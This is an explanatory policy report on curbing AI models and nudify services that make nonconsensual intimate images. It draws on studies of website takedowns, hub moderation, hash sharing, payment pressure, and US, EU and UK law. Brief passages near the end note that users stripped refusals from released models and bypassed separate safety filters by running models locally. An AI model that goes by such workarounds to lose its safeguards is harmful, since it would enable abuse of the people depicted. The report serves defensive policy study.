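Two of the largest online venues for sex advertising in the US closed within two weeks in 2018. Craigslist removed its personal ads on 23 March, after Congress passed a law that made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. The Justice Department seized Backpage on 6 April. In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher measured what happened to the visitors, the advertisements and several kinds of crime.

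Total traffic to ten leading escort sites, including Backpage, recovered to about 50% of its earlier level after one month and 64% after six. The number of advertisements on 14 sites recovered more fully, nearly reaching its earlier level within six months. Including smaller sites would raise the traffic figures, and advertisers who posted the same ad on several sites would inflate the advertisement count. Zeng and colleagues write that the rise elsewhere nearly matched the loss within a month, but traffic at 50% of its earlier level does not fit that description well.

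Advertisers returned faster than their audience, probably because they had an income to protect. The same could happen with AI models if archivers re-uploaded the files faster than users found the new copies.

The researchers tested whether crime changed more after the closures in cities that had relied more on the two sites. Across 153 cities, they found no effect on reports of sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. They therefore found neither the benefits that supporters of the law hoped for nor the violence that opponents feared. But the data could miss a moderate effect, because the average city had only about 0.1 reported trafficking cases per 100,000 people a month and reports depend on police effort.

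### Seizures of services that sell cyberattacks

A DDoS attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. They are probably the closest parallel to nudify services, because both run on the operator's equipment and require no skill from the customer.

In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of those operating at the time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of them came back under new addresses, half of those within 19 hours. In May 2023 the FBI seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. Customers were slower to return. After the first seizures, the new addresses had 80–90% less traffic than the old ones, even though most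 had almost the same name.

The researchers also had four separate counts of attacks, so they could measure harm as well as visits. They used models to estimate how far weekly attacks departed from the usual trend and seasonal pattern after the December 2022 seizures, and did the same for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The table converts their results into percentages.

| Source of the attack counts | After the December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021, without a takedown |
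|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot, another network of decoy servers | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, a security company (UDP attacks, the type most associated with booters) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own published counts | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

All four drops in attacks after the seizures are statistically significant, but in two of the sources attacks had fallen about as much the previous Christmas. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may overstate the effect of the takedown alone. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the second round of seizures had no significant effect on them.

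Attacks recovered even though the reopened sites had lost most of their visitors. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both rounds of takedowns, and new small ones opened. Judged only by traffic to the reopened sites, the operation would have looked like a lasting success. A takedown of nudify services could be misjudged in the same way if researchers tracked the closed services' new addresses but not their competitors.

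### A harassment forum that came back

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members are known for organising harassment of transgender people, among others. In August 2022 a campaign on Twitter began pressing internet companies to stop serving it. Cloudflare, which protected the forum from DDoS attacks, dropped it on 3 September, and several other firms followed. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another week in October.

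Vu, Hutchings and Anderson recorded posts and web traffic for four months after Cloudflare stopped serving the forum. Visitors moved from one of the forum's addresses to the next as companies cut each one off, and members talked on Telegram until the forum returned. Posting at its main rival did not rise significantly. By the end of the year, the forum was about half as active as before. The publicity also attracted 1,488 new members, whose posts were unusually toxic for the first few weeks.

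The researchers report that 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. These percentages are misleading because they appear to include everyone who had posted since 2013, many of whom must have quit years before the campaign. The halving of daily activity is better evidence, but it may have been temporary. The researchers add that the forum had more interruptions after the study period and at some point seems to have regained its earlier level of activity.

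### How far the results apply to models

People join a forum for the other members, so it loses much of its value if only a few of them move to its new site. A copied model works just as well without other users. The 7% of r/fatpeoplehate that reappeared on Voat is therefore a poor guide to how much image-making would continue after the loss of a model-sharing hub, especially among people who already have the files.

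Piracy is a closer comparison because films and music, like AI models, can be copied perfectly. Zeng and colleagues describe the research as divided, with some studies finding that action against major piracy sites reduced piracy and increased legal sales, and others finding that users moved to other sites with little overall effect. People who pirate films could buy them instead, but someone who wants a fake nude of a particular woman has no legal way to get one without her consent. Users who mainly want pornography do have plenty of alternatives.

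Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders after a newspaper article about child sexual abuse material on the site, a step similar to a mass deletion by a model hub. Brown and colleagues cite a study of web traffic that found users moved to competing sites. Those sites already had large libraries, so users did not need copies of the deleted videos. Someone who loses access to a model may likewise turn to a general image editor.

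The results apply better to a hub's other functions, such as helping people find models, than to its file storage. Booter customers evidently had trouble finding the new addresses even when the names had barely changed. But finding a site again is easier for people who are in touch with each other. Kiwi Farms announced each new address on Telegram, and members of an organised archiving group can do the same for models.

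Technical help can also move with the people who give it. Ahmed cites research on r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, whose members were more likely than r/fatpeoplehate members to rebuild their old connections on Voat. A close group of model-makers would probably keep teaching each other after a ban, while strangers who met through a hub's comment sections would find that harder.

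The booter results apply best to hosted services. They suggest that if police seized a group of nudify services, some operators would quit, the rest would return within days with far fewer visitors, and rivals would take over much of the demand within weeks.

### When reductions lasted

The main studies followed these closures for between six weeks and a little over nine months, so they don't show whether any reduction lasted a full year. The clearest lasting reduction was in hate speech on Reddit. Reddit controlled the most convenient substitutes, which were other forums on its own site, and it banned copies as they appeared. Amazon had no such control over the ten services that Parler's users could turn to. A model hub can likewise remove re-uploads from its own site but has no control over other hosts.

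Reductions also lasted longer when the people running a service gave up. Nearly half of the booters in the first round never returned, and one operator wrote after the seizures that the income was too risky. The owner of Kiwi Farms, by contrast, found new suppliers each time and eventually set up his own hosting company. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that cutting off a forum's suppliers is unlikely to work unless its key maintainers are also arrested or otherwise deterred. Research on online drug markets partly supports this. Zeng and colleagues cite one study in which action against individual sellers reduced later sales without a matching rise on other sites, whereas the closure of Silk Road, then the best-known market, spread the trade across many smaller ones.

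People who maintain model archives may be harder to deter than booter operators in some ways, because many are volunteers with no income to lose and any of them can keep a full copy of the archive. But volunteers may also have less reason to risk prosecution.

Pressure also has to continue for its effects to last. The Twitter campaign against Kiwi Farms had nearly stopped by the time the forum came back. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. The advertising campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

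## What the evidence means for governing modified models

Removing a model probably does the most good if it happens before people have copied the file and the nearest substitutes disappear at the same time. Hubs, their suppliers, lawmakers and the original developers can each help with part of this. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of any of their options on AI misuse, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence.

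### Removal on notice

A hub spends the least by waiting for a complaint and then deleting the file. EU law already encourages this. Gorwa and Veale explain that a host can become liable for an illegal upload if it knows about it and doesn't remove it quickly. The knowledge has to be specific, and the illegality must be clear enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise without a detailed investigation.

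A model named after an actress, with an explicit sample picture, probably meets that standard. A general image editor that will undress anyone may not, because someone has to run it to find out that it does. Gorwa and Veale therefore suggest "evidence packs", standard forms that set out what a complainant should submit, such as records of misuse elsewhere. A small hub could then act on a complaint without doing all the analysis itself.

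A hub could make each notice more effective by checking everything else the same account has posted, which Hugging Face apparently did not do in 2025. Twenty accounts supplied most of the recorded downloads of uncensored language models, so these checks could cover much of the supply. Prolific accounts often hold lawful work too, but a hub can review an account without closing it.

### Matching copies across hubs

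Hubs could share the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of the files they delete and block uploads of any file that matches. A hash is only a short string of characters, so nobody could use it to rebuild a model.

Sharing hashes of deleted models would work best against archivers, who copy files in bulk. If Hugging Face had received a list of hashes in May 2025, it could have caught many of the 5,000 or more re-uploads of Civitai's deleted models, provided the archivers had not altered the files. Many archived copies seem unaltered, since Wang and colleagues found two repositories with the same 9,982 files.

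Exact matching fails once a file changes, because changing even one number among millions gives the file a completely different ordinary hash. People often convert and compress models for harmless reasons, and the result has a new hash even though it behaves much like the original. A model retrained from scratch also has a new hash. Hash lists would therefore slow the copying of archives but would not stop people who can make replacements.

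Platforms can match images using hashes that stay similar when an image is resized or slightly edited. The UK's new rules on intimate images rely on image hashing. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report. The law firm JMW says in *Non-consensual intimate images* that the aim is for one report to remove the image from several platforms and block every new upload. Hubs have no equally simple way to match models. They could run two models on the same requests and compare the results, but this takes more computing power and can give wrong results.

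Sharing lists of removed models would also spread one hub's mistakes and rules to other hubs. Civitai deleted every model of a real person, including those nobody had used for anything sexual, and another hub may reasonably want to keep some of them. Each entry would need to give the reason for removal so that other hubs could apply their own rules and uploaders could appeal.

### Testing before publication

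Notices and hash lists work only after someone has found the model. A hub could instead test models before publishing them, when few copies exist. Acting early matters because users stockpile files when they expect a removal. Gorwa and Veale quote a Civitai user who responded to stricter rules in 2023 by spending an hour "downloading all the celebrities".

Hugging Face can't thoroughly test millions of models, but it doesn't need to, because downloads are heavily concentrated on a few popular ones. A hub could accept an upload but keep it out of search results and rankings until it passed a test, and test it again if it became popular. AI Forensics' prototype suggests that much of this could be automated, at least for image-editing apps.

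The choice of models to test should not depend on what uploaders say about them. In 2023 Civitai had staff review new images from models that their uploaders had labelled as depicting a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale point out that people who intend abuse are unlikely to volunteer for review.

Testing whether a model can make child abuse imagery poses a legal problem, because a successful test produces an illegal picture. British law now lets ministers permit organisations to hold tools that make such images so that they can test what models can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, says in *Harm without limits* (2026) that it is ready to do this testing before and after models are released.

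### Limits on search and hosted computing

Gorwa and Veale found that hubs generally prefer measures short of deletion. They can require a login, switch off browser demos, or remove a model from their popular pages. Some uploaders ask for contact details before a download, but hubs don't verify them, so Gorwa and Veale suggest the requirement may be little more than "friction theatre".

These measures assume that many users will give up when a task becomes harder. Seizures of booters provide some support for this, since the sites lost most of their visitors when they moved to new addresses. The main weakness of these measures is that the model file is still available. When Meta restricted its first LLaMA language model to researchers in 2023, someone soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

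Limits on hosted computing don't have this weakness, because users of a hosted app never had a copy of the model. Requiring output checks on hosted image editors may therefore reduce casual misuse more than deleting the same number of model files.

Such a limit has to cover every route to the model. After X restricted the Grok chatbot to paying users in January 2026, journalists found that people could still use it for free through Grok's own website and mobile app, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* by Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian. The paper explains that one model can have several interfaces, so closing one may only send people to another.

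### Payment companies and search engines

Payment companies have probably had more influence on model hubs than any law so far. Their pressure led Civitai to delete an estimated 50,000 models of real people. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked card networks and services such as PayPal to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools to make them.

Payment pressure works on people who need the money. Most makers of Civitai's "Celebrity" models earned almost nothing there, so they had little to lose. Operators of nudify services have much more at stake. Ding and colleagues cite Indicator's estimate that the market for these services is worth more than $36 million. Some of the services accept cryptocurrency, which would let them keep committed customers, but a teenager with a bank card might not bother to get any.

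Payment companies can also demand far more than the law requires. They pushed Civitai to remove several kinds of lawful images, and users could not appeal to a court. Now that the EU and the UK have defined unlawful nudify tools, payment companies could limit their demands to products that meet those definitions.

Removing nudify sites from search results would directly affect only about a quarter of visits to the largest ones. But the effect on new customers could be larger, because people who type in an address usually know the site already.

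Search engines have plenty of room for improvement. Ding and colleagues describe 6,000 Google searches that the researcher Genevieve Oh ran on 100 public figures. When Oh combined a person's name with the word "deepfake", 99.69% of the searches returned a site with sexual deepfakes on the first page. The attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to add warnings and steer people away from such results. Britain's search advertisements against DDoS services worked only while they ran, but search engines could keep a warning up permanently without removing anything lawful.

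### Domain seizures and lawsuits

In June 2026 the US government seized two domains belonging to a large site for sexual deepfakes of famous women. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for New Jersey, calls this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

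No one has published a measurement of what happened to those 4 million monthly views. A seizure takes away the address but not the videos users have saved, and about half of the booters that lost their domains in December 2022 came back under new ones. The arrest may matter more than the seizure, since lasting reductions after other closures often came where the people running the service gave up.

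Lawsuits can also target the operators. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and Ding and colleagues report that ten have since shut down. They argue that closing sites prevents new images, whereas deleting published pictures does not. Those ten sites can no longer make images, but the figure doesn't show how many customers went elsewhere, and ISD found 181 nudify sites and similar tools in 2026.

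Suppliers could cut off more of these services at once. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 sites and Google provided sign-in for 53. Ding and colleagues expect that cutting off such suppliers would work about as well as it did against MrDeepFakes. This is a little optimistic, because posting rose on other sites after MrDeepFakes closed, and Kiwi Farms repeatedly found new suppliers. But a nudify service can't make images while its servers are down, so even a temporary interruption prevents some harm.

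### US law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a sexually explicit fake of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. The offense applies only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm. The Act also lets the government take property used to commit the crime, including domains. Since May 2026, it has required public platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

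The Act's removal duty covers "intimate visual depictions". A woman could use it to remove an explicit sample image from a model's page, but apparently not to remove the model, because a model file is not a picture. Ding and colleagues criticise the law for dealing only with distribution. Victims have to find and report each picture, and the people who make the pictures can keep producing more.

Some state laws go further. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator if someone used it to make an unlawful deepfake and it lacked reasonable safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in early 2026 that no federal law explicitly banned tools designed to make child abuse imagery.

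### The EU ban

The EU's ban applies to the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits companies and individuals from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child abuse material.

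A system made for another purpose is also illegal if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This rule could affect the Hugging Face image editors whose models complied in AI Forensics' tests. According to the reference site *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the ban also covers systems already on the market.

The ban's implications for open-weight models are less clear. The test for foreseeable misuse covers only images that people can make without "significant technical modification". If adding a small LoRA counts as significant, the developer of the original model faces little risk. If it doesn't, any image generator that is easy to fine-tune could be at risk. Under the regulation, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, and corrective measures should take account of how the developer released it, including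 as open source. Courts and regulators will have to decide what that requires of a developer who can't recall released weights.

The ban refers to AI "systems". An uploader might argue that a LoRA isn't one, because it is an add-on file that can't make a picture without a larger model and software to run it. Offering it for free would not be a defence by itself, because the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an annotated copy of the law, include providers who charge nothing.

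The ban on using these systems has a bigger gap because it applies to a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word leaves out personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses such a system at home to make fake nudes of a colleague therefore appears to fall outside this part of the ban, although he may be breaking national criminal law.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models add little here. They require developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, people who modify a model take on these duties only if the change is substantial, which roughly means that it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A LoRA trained on a gaming computer uses far less, so its maker will usually have no duties under those rules.

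### UK law

The UK has created separate offences for the two kinds of tool. *Purported intimate image generators*, a section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply something "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering tools that "can" generate such images. The difference matters for general image editors, which can make fake nudes but have other purposes.

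The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), its guidance for police on these offences, on 15 October. Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of someone without their consent is a separate crime. The law firm Wiggin writes in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) that the government brought that offence into force after the controversy over Grok.

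The offence for child abuse tools in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is stricter because it also covers possession. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence applies to programs, electronic files and services, so it clearly covers a LoRA made for this purpose, including copies downloaded before a takedown. It may not have taken effect yet. In August 2026 the official text still marked it as not in force, although the law firm Kingsley Napley had written in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act would take effect on 29 June.

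The table compares what each law covers.

| Law | Supplying a tool | Keeping a copy | Making an image at home | Publishing an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Yes | No | Apparently not | No |
| UK offence for nudify tools | Yes | No | Covered by a separate offence | Covered by other laws |
| UK offence for child abuse tools | Yes | Yes | Covered by other laws | Covered by other laws |

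A hub that stores a child abuse tool for a user does not commit the UK offence if it doesn't know what the file is and removes it promptly once it finds out. This protects honest hosts, but it could also discourage them from testing their models, because they may find something they are obliged to act on. A duty to test high-risk models would reduce this problem.

All these laws depend on enforcement across borders. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, limited access to platforms' data and suspects abroad can hinder British prosecutions over images made with Grok. Criminal law may still deter people who don't want to risk a conviction, but the forum records show little sign of this so far.

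### What developers can do before release

The company that trains a model can act before anyone else has a copy. One option is to remove certain material from the training data, which can limit what the model produces. DeepNude, for example, couldn't produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. But Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child abuse material after developers had filtered the data. Models can also combine things they learned separately, and users can add what is missing through further training.

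Filtering may still make takedowns more useful. If a model can't make sexual images on its own, most people will need an add-on file to make them, and a hub can remove that file. Deleting add-ons achieves much less if the original model can already make these images.

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests, or release it with a separate filter. Gorwa and Veale note that anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter. Refusals are part of the model itself, but people can remove them from recent models, as they did with GLM-5.3 in 2026.

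Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful retraining. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that this approach requires developers to define the harms clearly in advance, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model. Sexual images of real people are easier to define than most harms, so they may be a good place to start.

Staged release means offering a model on the developer's own servers first and publishing the weights later, if at all. The developer can see how people misuse the model and fix it while no one else has a copy. Staged release delays the benefits of open models, and people who want to misuse a model may choose a competitor's instead. But individual releases matter, since uploads of real-person models and uncensored language models tended to rise after new open-weight models came out.

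Licences are the weakest of these options. Some open models come with a licence that forbids certain uses, such as making realistic images of people without saying that they are artificial. An anonymous hobbyist has little reason to fear a lawsuit for breaking it. Gorwa and Veale add that a hub would have to interpret many different licences, with vague terms such as "realistic", and that powerful complainants could use the licences to get satire removed. At best, a licence gives a developer grounds to ask a hub to delete a particular fine-tune.

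### Costs for lawful users

How much these measures restrict legitimate uses depends mainly on how broad they are. The EU ban leaves out cartoons, pictures of invented people and anything the person depicted has explicitly agreed to. Civitai's ban is much broader and covers some fan art. Gorwa and Veale found many complaints from Civitai's users in 2023 that automatic moderation was deleting legitimate models while leaving up some of the worst.

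People can also abuse fast removal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, has said the TAKE IT DOWN Act is vague, too broad and lacks adequate safeguards against misuse. A politician could report an embarrassing but lawful picture, and a platform with 48 hours to respond might delete it to be safe. Gorwa and Veale recommend appeals and outside oversight for model hubs.

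Adult performers have particular reason to worry about how hosts will respond to the ban on nudify tools. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of adult content and tightened their checks in response to separate UK restrictions on pornography. Creators feared that those restrictions could criminalise consensual work. Hosts may react to the nudify ban in the same way. Under EU law, a performer could still sell images from a model of herself if the service reliably records her consent. This would protect her from impostors, but she would have to trust the service with her identity.

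Restrictions can also hinder research. The UK offence for child abuse tools has defences for the intelligence agencies, the regulator Ofcom and people who act to prevent or investigate crime. An independent researcher would have to prove that the last defence applied, which may deter some. Similar caution about uncensored language models could make it harder for security teams to study attacks.

Testing, appeals and legal advice also cost more per user at a small hub. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. If only the largest hosts can afford to comply, a few companies will decide which models most people can find, and a shared blocklist would give them even more power.

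Strict rules could also push lawful users towards hosts that reject moderation, as Reddit's 2018 ban sent some beginners to MrDeepFakes. By late 2023, developers had launched a peer-to-peer model marketplace designed so that nobody could moderate it. Hubs can reduce this risk by keeping general tools and non-sexual work available and by explaining removals to uploaders.

### Tracking what happens after an intervention

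Ding and colleagues argue that separate measures fail partly because each deals with one piece of a connected system. They sort the technology behind synthetic intimate imagery into 11 categories, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors. Laws and company policies often cover only one or two of these, and state laws differ on who counts as the creator of an image.

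They recommend a shared database that tracks all 11 categories over time. Researchers could then test, for example, whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of nudify apps or only the number of models on Civitai. No such database exists yet. Because it would also be a directory of abusive tools, its operators would have to restrict access and publish only totals.

The database would be most useful if it included figures from before each intervention. Prosecutors can't announce a seizure in advance, but they could record traffic to the site and its main rivals for a few months beforehand. Hubs could also record downloads before changing their rules, at very little cost.
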